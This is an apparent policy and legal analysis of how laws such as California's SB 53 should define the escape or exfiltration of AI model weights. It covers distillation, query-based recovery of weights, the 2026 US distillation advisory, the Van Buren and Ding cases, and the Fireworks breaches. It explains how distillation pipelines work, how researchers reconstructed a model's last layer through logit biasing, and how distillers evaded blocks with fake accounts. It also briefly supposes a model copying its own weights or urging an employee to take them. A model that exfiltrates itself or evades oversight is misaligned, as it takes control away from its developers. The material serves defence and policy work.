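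New York's bill once offered an alternative, as a spokesman for its Senate sponsor said in September 2025 that it could cover events that "haven't yet led to harm". The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and a political group funded by tech investors then lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53, and it credits the sponsors with keeping stronger accountability provisions. For incident reports, the main remaining differences from SB 53 are the shorter deadline and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. New York's regulator can also make rules under the amended act, so it could explain what "results in" means, though it probably couldn't remove the harm condition.

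Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that any federal law should let an agency change which incidents companies must report. California's law gives no agency that power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover "critical safety incident". Legislators would therefore have to initiate any change to the harm condition, and in November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the act.

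## The view that copying a model's abilities counts as taking the model

A company can gain many of the abilities of a rival's model without its weights by sending the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. US security agencies and some developers treat this as a way of taking the model because they care about who ends up with the capability. The practice also worries officials who want to keep advanced AI from China. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), it could undercut US limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese developers.

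People who make this argument seldom use the word "escape", but they extend the reasoning behind the broad view. If the law should ignore how strangers got a copy, because the danger is the same, it could also ignore whether they got the file or only the model's abilities.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher belongs to someone else, the process goes roughly like this:

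1. The distiller picks an ability, such as programming, and writes or generates a large number of prompts that call for it.
2. Software sends the prompts to the teacher through its API, the connection that lets customers' programs query a model, and saves the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the software saves that too.
3. The distiller throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
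4. Training software adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to give the saved answers to the same prompts.

In the last step, the software goes through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and looks up the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 10% gives a penalty of about 2.3, and one of 50% gives about 0.7. Lowering the total penalty makes the student answer more like the teacher, and no step requires the teacher's weights.

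Buying a model's answers costs far less than training the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to Fortune (2026), so a billion tokens would cost $50,000, compared with a reported $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. The distiller also has to pay for a student model good enough to learn from the answers, so catching up costs more than the answers alone.

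Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation, because it uses the same kind of answers that customers pay to receive. Those answers also take up little space. A billion tokens of text is about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of a 2-terabyte file of weights.

### Recovering real weights through queries

Some researchers use a model's answers to work out its actual weights. This is sometimes called "model extraction", but *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats that term as another name for "distillation". The difference matters for any definition based on weights, because a distiller is trying to produce a model that performs about as well as the original on certain tasks, not to recover the original's weights.

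Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reported the first recovery of precise weights from commercial language models through queries. Another team found the same weakness at about the same time.

The researchers targeted the last layer. Just before a language model produces a token, its calculations have produced a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. The last layer multiplies that list by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The scores therefore contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Suppose a toy model has a list of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each answer is five scores, but given two answers that aren't multiples of each other, every later answer is a sum of multiples of those two.

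Carlini and colleagues collected a set of scores for each of many random prompts and counted how many sets were independent. This count is the length of the list, known as the model's width. A standard calculation on the same scores then gives the table of weights, except for a mathematical transformation that can't be worked out from the answers.

OpenAI's customers couldn't see the model's score for every token, but they could see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time to bring them into the top five, compared their probabilities with that of a fixed fifth token, and subtracted the amount they had added. By repeating this, they could reconstruct every score.

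| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths. The researchers did not go on to recover the layer in cases where the table gives an estimate, and they deleted the data they had collected.

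The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, such as about 262 million, or 0.4%, in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, whose calculations are harder to reverse. They also left open whether their attack was any more dangerous than distillation.

OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), other researchers use "stealing" for a different goal, which is to copy commercial embedding models by training new models on their outputs. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers.

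Query-based recovery fits the idea of exfiltration fairly well because an outsider obtains some of the developer's actual weights, though whether a partial copy is enough is a separate question. Distillation doesn't fit, however capable the student model becomes.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" gives more detail than earlier US accusations. The agencies allege that the companies took billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how the companies develop AI.

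| Company | Alleged period | Some of the models it allegedly used | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | The Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
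| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Its own models |

The agencies say the companies got around regional restrictions through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data the company got through distillation.

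Some of the dates conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But two of the listed models came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek kept updating both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't undermine the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

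In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). It later accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over several weeks, which a busy programmer could match, so the pattern would be visible only to someone who could connect the accounts.

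### "Extraction", "distillation" and "theft"

NSA, CISA and FBI describe the activity in their executive summary as "distillation" and as "extraction" of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities". The summary doesn't use the word "theft" or mention weights, and the agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique. But they accuse the companies of "unauthorized access", by which they mean access to a service in breach of its terms of use. California's reporting law uses the same phrase for access to the weights.

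Other sources have been less careful. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) described extraction as stealing. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), went further and called it "industrial-scale theft". Just Security describes people allegedly linked to DeepSeek as "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's API. The data would have been the model's answers, but a reader who knows the word from California's law could easily think that the weights had been taken.

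A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stays closer to the agencies' wording. It includes a finding about "capabilities extracted from American models" and recommends measures against "illicit extraction".

### How China and the companies replied

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Stan knew of no company that had publicly rebutted the specific allegations two days after the advisory came out (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Alibaba had also declined to comment on Anthropic's earlier accusation.

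Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "self-reliance". The commerce ministry called them groundless, but also defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry had made a similar case in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's CSET).

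The ministry's general defense of distillation doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts and hidden locations, but it raises a fair question about whether training on another model's answers is wrong in itself.

### How a distilled model differs from a stolen one

The view has to depend on where a model's abilities came from, not only on what they are. A company that trained an equally good model entirely by itself would also gain the capability, but nobody would say it had taken anything. The origin of the abilities is much harder to establish for a distilled model than for a stolen file, which an investigator can compare with the original number by number. Even if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as the agencies allege, outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from those answers.

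A distiller also gets less than a thief who copies the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A student model mainly learns the abilities that the distiller asks about, and only as well as its own size and training allow. The thief gets all of the original model's abilities, including any that the developer's filters hide from customers.

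The same memo also warns that distillation lets foreign companies strip out security protocols. A distilled model may not refuse dangerous requests unless its developer trains it to, whereas a stolen model comes with its safety training, though the thief can remove it. A distilled model could therefore be more dangerous than the original in some hands, even if it is weaker. This is a good reason to take distillation seriously, but the danger depends on what the new model can do, not on where the original's weights are.

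The two events also call for different responses. A developer that notices distillation in progress can close accounts or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to modify a conversation's history, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. The developer can't take back answers it has already given, but it can make later ones less useful to distillers. None of these measures helps once someone has a full copy of the weights.

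### Terms of service and ordinary use

Someone who distills a model without permission may have broken only a contract. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Using false identities to open thousands of accounts could well break other laws, but the wrong would then be the deception. A company that breached the terms by distilling the model through one account under its real name would have gained the same abilities.

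A definition that covered all distillation would also cover practices that nobody wants to ban. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on GPT-4o's answers, some of the abilities of OpenAI's model may have reached Thinking Machines through Moonshot's. It is hard to see where a rule based on capability alone would stop.

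Some of the advisory's examples are borderline. Moonshot's list of models includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and review its own software, which is the purpose Anthropic sells it for.

A narrower definition might separate these cases by permission, covering only distillation that breaks the teacher's terms. But each developer would then decide what counts as an escape through its terms of service, and could change the answer by editing them. A developer with 72 hours to report would also struggle to say when the 72 hours began, because no single answer turns a customer into a distiller, whereas the theft of a file is complete at a particular moment. Volume alone doesn't prove distillation, since heavy business use can produce some of the same signals, as eSecurity Planet points out.

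### The cheaper route

Supporters of the capability view reply that if the law punishes a break-in but ignores distillation through 25,000 fake accounts, a sensible rival will open the accounts because that route is cheaper. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that a sponsor of the bill in Congress made much the same point in October 2026, arguing that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation.

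Lawmakers can address the incentive without calling distillation an escape. They could penalize the use of fake accounts, or require developers to report large distillation campaigns under a separate term. The bill in Congress takes a similarly direct approach by providing for federal guidance on distillation attacks. Sandbox escapes already cause confusion about whether any weights are missing, and a separate term for distillation would spare regulators the same confusion.

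New York's 2025 bill, as the legislature passed it that June, covered some distilled models but didn't make distillation a safety incident. It counted a model as a frontier model if someone had made it by distilling another frontier model and had spent more than $5 million on computing to do so. Without this clause, a developer could have kept a powerful model outside the law because distillation had made it cheap to train. The bill's list of safety incidents referred to theft, release or escape "of the model weights". Distillation could therefore produce a new frontier model, with weights that could later escape, while the original developer's weights stayed where they were.

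## Whether it should matter who moved the weights and with what permission

An outside hacker, an insider who abuses legitimate access, an employee who makes a mistake, or the model itself could move a copy of the weights out of the controlled environment. The theft view covers the hacker and the dishonest insider, while the broad view covers all four. The incident definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) doesn't name any of them. It uses the word "unauthorized", so a developer has to determine what the mover had permission to do. This is harder for insiders, who had some permission, than for a hacker, who had none.

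### Van Buren and the engineer with a private drive

The leading U.S. decision on insiders and computer access is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his patrol-car computer and his own valid login, although department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. It applies to anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access.

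The Court held that Van Buren hadn't broken this law. The statute says that people exceed their access when they use it to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain", and the decision depended largely on the word "so". Prosecutors argued that "so" referred to all the circumstances, including the bribe. The Court decided that it referred only to the method the statute had just mentioned, using a computer that the person may access. The reason for the search was therefore irrelevant. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", since a person either can or cannot enter a given part of the system. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the law by taking files from Folder X, but not by taking files from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose.

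Suppose an engineer at an AI company, whose job includes reading the weights, copies them to a private drive to sell them. Under *Van Buren*, the engineer probably hasn't violated the hacking law, even if company policy forbids the copying, because the engineer was allowed to access the weights. If "unauthorized access" means the same thing in a state AI law, the engineer's access was authorized under that law too.

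The answer changes if the engineer may run the model but not open the raw files, because getting around that block means passing a gate that was down. RAND's advice to let staff reach the weights only through restrictive software therefore also makes a dishonest engineer look more like a hacker in law. A company without such software may have only a written rule, and the Court left open whether a written rule can be a gate. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, had urged the Court to require a technical barrier, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. According to a commentary in Lawfare, one footnote in the ruling suggests that the test might be whether someone got past a password check.

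### Why a state law could mean something else

The Court relied on a definition that state AI laws don't have. It conceded that the prosecutors "might have a point" if it had only the phrase "exceeds authorized access" to interpret. SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "unauthorized", "access" and "exfiltration" aren't among them. A state court would have to start from ordinary usage, and many people would say that an engineer who opens the weights in order to sell them is doing something unauthorized. But the Court also found that "access" has a settled technical meaning in computing, entering a system or part of one, and a state court could adopt that meaning.

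A broad reading of "unauthorized" would also have milder consequences under SB 53. The Court warned that the prosecutors' interpretation could make criminals of people who check sports scores at work or use a pseudonym on Facebook, though it said it would have reached the same result without this concern. SB 53's incident rule requires a company to file a report and doesn't punish anyone for looking at weights, so the downside of a broad reading would be extra reports.

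California's own computer-crime law is another reason to expect a different answer. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code covers anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" computer data. Even before *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for California and several other states, had limited the federal law to restrictions on access, not use. But in one of the cases where it did so, *United States v. Christensen*, it read the state law more broadly. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* says the court distinguished the federal law, which criminalizes unauthorized access, from the California law, which criminalizes unauthorized taking or use.

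On this reading, the engineer with the private drive may have committed a state crime without committing the federal one. Blavin (2015) explains in *Scope of computer crime law upturned* that the court reasoned the words "without permission" would be redundant if the access had to be unauthorized. But California's courts don't all agree. JD Supra describes a 2007 state decision that equated unauthorized access with "breaking into a computer", and an earlier one that emphasized unpermitted use.

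The California Court of Appeal limited the permission requirement in *Teran v. Superior Court* (2025). Diana Teran had worked for the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Years later, she sent a colleague at the district attorney's office some court rulings about deputies, and prosecutors accused her of using the department's data without permission. The court stopped the prosecution, holding that the requirement makes sense only where the computer's owner has "some dominion over, or right to control," how people use the data. The department had no such control over public court rulings. An AI company has that control over secret weights but has given up most of it over weights it has published, so this part of section 502 probably doesn't cover an employee who takes home a copy of an open-weight model.

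### How far "unauthorized" reaches

SB 53's item on weights covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", provided the harm condition is met. It isn't obvious whether "unauthorized" applies only to access or also to modification and exfiltration.

Courts usually apply an adjective at the start of a list of parallel nouns to every noun in the list, unless another adjective appears partway through. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that an insurance policy covering "direct physical loss of or damage to" property required the damage to be direct and physical too. SB 53's item has nearly the same structure. In *Teran*, the California Court of Appeal likewise applied "without permission" to "makes use of", the last of the three verbs that follow it.

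The legislature is also very unlikely to have intended the definition to cover authorized modifications. Developers often train a finished model further, which modifies its weights. If authorized modifications counted, a developer would have to report its own routine update as a weights incident whenever the updated model caused an injury.

"Unauthorized" probably applies to "exfiltration" too, since it has to apply to "modification", in the middle of the list, and it would be odd for it to stop there. The one decent argument against this reading is that exfiltration is already unauthorized under NIST's definition, which makes "unauthorized exfiltration" redundant. But a little redundancy is easier to accept than an adjective that stops partway through a list. Either reading requires the exfiltration to be without permission, because the adjective applies or because the noun implies it.

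For insiders, it matters more that each act needs its own permission. An engineer can have permission to read the weights but not to take them away.

| Who moves a copy out | Was the access unauthorized? | Was the exfiltration unauthorized? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker with a stolen password | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer who gets around a block on the raw files | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer who may read the files and copies them to a private drive | Not under *Van Buren* | Yes |
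| An employee who may move the files and picks the wrong server | Not under *Van Buren* | Probably, unless "exfiltration" requires a thief |
| A model that has permission to read its own files | Not by the same reasoning | Yes |

*Van Buren* therefore creates less of a gap in SB 53 than it first seems to. Under that ruling, the last three cases might not count as "unauthorized access," but at least two of them would still count as "exfiltration." A law that mentioned only unauthorized access would be much weaker against insiders.

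The model in the last row also shows why it helps to leave the actor out. The federal hacking law applies to "whoever" does certain things, which almost certainly doesn't include software. SB 53's item doesn't specify who must act.

### The duty to protect unreleased weights

The same act does mention insiders elsewhere. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The act doesn't set a minimum level of security, so the developer's own framework determines how much protection it must provide.

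The wording helps show what "unauthorized" means, because a word normally has the same meaning throughout a statute. Here it describes a transfer, and an "internal" party can make that transfer. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights but sends them to a friend seems to be the kind of person the drafters had in mind. A company could reply that an internal party might also be an employee who breaks into an off-limits folder, which would be consistent with *Van Buren*. That reading is possible, but it would leave out the insiders best placed to take the weights.

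A lawyer could use the same comparison to argue the opposite, that the legislature knew how to mention insiders and chose not to in the incident definition. This argument is weak because the definition doesn't mention outsiders either, so the same reasoning would exclude them too.

Two other words in the duty are less clear. "Unreleased" could describe weights that the developer hasn't published, or the weights of a model that it hasn't yet launched. The difference matters because most leading models are sold through an API while their weights remain secret. The first reading is better because the phrase refers to the release of weights, not of models. "Parties" is an awkward word for a model that copies itself. The drafters did consider what models might do, but in a separate item, which requires the framework to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal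 use.

### Linwei Ding and the files from Google

Under trade-secret law, an insider's liability depends on whether the copying was authorized and what the person intended, not on whether they were allowed to open the file. The federal statute, *Theft of trade secrets* in the U.S. Code, applies to a person who "without authorization copies, duplicates," downloads, uploads or sends a secret. The person must also intend to use the secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner.

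Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he "was authorized to access" confidential information about those data centers as part of his job. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account. He avoided immediate detection in part by pasting the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. The indictment describes this as exfiltration, so federal prosecutors have used the word for someone with valid access.

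None of the charges concerned model weights. The seven categories of trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, the systems built from them, the software that manages them and a network card. Weights are far too large to take by pasting text into a notes application. The case is useful on permission and intent, but it isn't a precedent for what counts as taking a model.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Van Buren*, but that worry has less force here because prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant had the required intent,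 not just that the defendant broke a company rule.

Economic espionage requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions for lack of such evidence but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in the judge's words, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Both sets of charges covered the same files and uploads, but Ding's intent affected the possible sentence, because each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

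In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

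### What a developer knows when a report is due

How Google discovered Ding's uploads is at least as relevant to reporting laws as the verdict. Google detected some new uploads in early December 2023 and questioned him on December 8. He said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Another employee had been scanning his badge at the office that week to hide that he was in China. Google searched his past network activity only after learning, on December 29, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then found the year of earlier uploads.

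Suppose the files had been weights and a law had required Google to report any unauthorized copy within 15 days of December 8. The report would have been due on December 23, six days before Google discovered most of what Ding had done. A 72-hour deadline would have passed on December 11. On either date, Google could have honestly described Ding as a foolish employee who had since deleted the files. If the law covered only theft, Google might reasonably have decided it had nothing to report.

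Google was also in a fairly good position because it knew whose account had sent the files and could ask him about them. But Hugging Face had to disclose the July 2026 intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.

Such delays are the best argument for defining escape without regard to cause, as the broad view does. Intent takes even longer to establish. More than two and a half years passed between Google's first interview with Ding and the ruling on whether he had meant to help China, and the appeal isn't over.

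One objection to a neutral definition is that it puts a careless employee in the same category as a spy, and that employees who expect to be treated like spies will hide their mistakes. This is a real risk, since the person who sent a file to the wrong server is often the only one who knows. But the objection is mainly about punishment, because a company can treat honest mistakes leniently and still report them.

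### What neutrality leaves out

A definition of escape can ignore who moved the weights, but it must take permission into account, or it would cover every approved transfer to a cloud provider or an outside evaluator. The test should be whether the copy was allowed to be where it ended up. A developer should know which companies and people it has allowed to hold its weights, whereas a test based on whether the mover could open the file would raise the same problem as *Van Buren*.

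A hacker might still trick an administrator into approving a transfer, or a model might persuade one. Trade-secret law covers people who obtain a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", and a reporting law could similarly disregard approval obtained by deceit. The case is harder if a senior executive with the power to approve transfers approves one to a private venture. The law would then need to distinguish the company's permission from the executive's.

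Permission also depends on the developer's own rules. In *Van Buren*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected that the prosecutors' reading would make guilt depend on how an employer phrased its policy. A reporting law has a milder version of this problem, because a company that lets its staff keep weights on personal laptops would have fewer unauthorized copies to report than a stricter rival. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring developers to write down in advance where copies may go, so they couldn't approve a transfer after the fact.

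The cause still matters for almost everything that happens after the report, including what the developer must fix and whether it can trust its remaining copies. Prosecutors need to know whether a person acted deliberately, and sanctions make sense only if the government knows who benefited. A regulator would also want to distinguish a developer that left its weights in a public folder from one that lost them to a foreign intelligence agency.

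All this favors recording the cause separately and letting the developer update it. In *Ding*, the same event looked like a misunderstanding on December 8, theft by the end of the month and espionage to a jury two years later, before a judge decided that it was only theft. A form that required a single answer on the first day would have recorded the wrong cause. It also couldn't record mixed causes, such as when an employee takes the weights at a model's urging, so developers should be able to give more than one cause or say that they don't know.

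SB 53 comes close to this arrangement. The California Legislature required only four elements in the reporting mechanism, and none directly covers who or what was responsible. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to. California could therefore receive a prompt report of missing weights, after someone has been hurt, and never find out how they left. The Office of Emergency Services could probably add a question about the cause to its form, since the act doesn't limit the mechanism to those four elements. Requiring developers to answer it later, when they know, would probably take amending the act.

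## Whether access, a partial copy or a copy on another company's servers is enough

A definition of escape that doesn't depend on who caused it still has to specify what must happen to the weights. NIST's definition of exfiltration requires information to leave a system, while the EU's code of practice and California's law also count access. None of these texts specifies how much of a model must be involved, or whose servers count when a developer keeps its weights with another company. Two break-ins at the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026 raised both questions.

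### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it found someone using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached keys and other secrets that some customers had stored for model evaluation jobs. In its first notice, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (prompts and the models' answers).

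The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on October 23, and the next day an intruder used it to reach those machines "and then run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", in Fireworks' words, quoted by Greig. A workload is any computing job, so this could mean a program that ran a model or one that gathered files. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

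On November 9, Fireworks published an update on both intrusions. Its investigation had found that the early October breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal). David's summary has "incomplete model weights" instead of "incomplete models".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its credentials |
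| October 9 | Its first notice reports no evidence of access to customers' models |
| October 24 | An intruder reaches its development machines through a cloud provider |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion, a customer, that intruders accessed a small set of data |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include real customer data |
| November 9 | Fireworks reports that the October breach affected incomplete models |

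The first notice may have been accurate, since Fireworks had been investigating for only three days. But customers could easily read "no evidence of access" as "no access", and they didn't learn otherwise for another month.

The update is ambiguous too. "Incomplete" could describe a model that was still in training, or a finished model with some of its files missing. The Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses a word that means "unfinished", which favors the first reading. It also lists the weights among the data that the intruder "illegally accessed", but under a subheading that says they leaked out. Greig's headline says hackers stole data, while Fireworks' own word in the quoted passages is "impact", which could mean either access or theft. None of these accounts establishes that anyone copied the weights out.

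The attackers' motive doesn't establish whether they copied the model. Fireworks links the activity to a group that makes money by selling stolen access to language models. Such a group has little use for a half-trained model, but it might copy one anyway and try to sell it later.

### Whose weights and whose servers

The weights were in customers' accounts, and they were probably customized versions of models that anyone can download, since open-weight models are Fireworks' main business. A customer decides who in its own company can use its account, but Fireworks' internal credentials also worked on these accounts, so customers only partly controlled who could read their files.

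Ownership of the servers is a poor guide to who has lost control. In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion told its users that the incident "was not a breach of our systems", although the exposed data included transcripts of their chats. At Uber, by contrast, an attacker used a vendor's valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts never went off, according to David. Uber traces its incident to Fireworks, but no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all the customers' losses.

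A better approach is to look at who decides who can read or copy a particular file. If an intruder copies the weights to a different account with the same host, that copy is outside the controlled environment, even though both copies may be in the same building. A copy is also outside that environment if the host sends it to a subcontractor that the developer never approved.

Outside hosting can also delay reporting. California requires the developer of a frontier model to report, not a company that merely hosts it, so the state might not learn of an incident until the host has told the developer. Notion's experience suggests that this could take days. When Fireworks first contacted Notion on November 2, Notion examined the data and found only synthetic test material. On November 6, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed which data.

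If the data had been a frontier model's weights, and the law had treated access alone as enough, a 72-hour deadline might have run from November 6 to November 9. The developer would have had to report the access within a day of learning what the intruders had reached. Breach-notification laws for personal data often deal with this by requiring the host to alert the data's owner.

### Reading, running, copying and removing

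"Accessed" can describe several different acts, and a developer can undo some of them.

A computer reads a file by copying it into its own memory. If an intruder opens the weights on the developer's server, that temporary copy stays on the server, but opening them from a laptop sends the data to the laptop. Many cloud storage services log both as an ordinary request for a file, so the developer has to find out where the data went.

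The size of the file can help indicate whether a complete copy left. Suppose reliable records show that only 50 gigabytes left the network during an intrusion. A 2-terabyte file can't have left whole, even if it was compressed 16-fold to 125 gigabytes. But a customer's smaller model might have, since a model with 7 billion weights takes up only 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

An intruder can also run the model where it is, without copying the weights. Criminals do this for profit by using stolen credentials to send prompts to a language model, which leaves the victim with the bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million before victims cut off the access. Some groups resell the stolen access.

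It is debatable whether using a model with a stolen password counts as "unauthorized access" to its weights. The server uses the weights to produce every answer, but the person who sent the prompt never sees them. If this counted, every shared chatbot account would be an incident involving weights. An intruder who controls the server itself is more worrying, because they may be able to turn off the filters and monitoring and do as much harm as someone with a stolen copy. The developer can still end the intruder's access by shutting down the server.

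Attackers often gather data in one place inside the victim's network before sending it out. A copy of the weights made for this purpose is a serious warning, but the developer can still delete it, unlike a copy that has reached an outside machine.

| What the intruder does | What the intruder gains | Can the developer put an end to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the weights on the developer's server | Perhaps details of the model's structure | Yes |
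| Runs the model on the developer's server | Answers and free computing | Yes |
| Copies the weights within the developer's network | A copy ready to send out | Yes, if it finds the copy in time |
| Sends a copy to an outside machine | The model | No |
| Carries off a drive that holds the weights | The model | No |

Only the last of these acts removes anything in the everyday sense, and even then the developer normally has other copies. An intruder who deletes the weights without copying them sabotages the developer, but nobody else gains the model.

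The best argument for treating access as enough is that developers often can't tell whether someone who gained access also copied the weights. Logs may be missing, or an attacker may have altered them. Notion advised affected customers to treat their data as exposed and to change any passwords they had pasted into a chat. That is sensible for passwords, but a developer can't replace its weights as easily.

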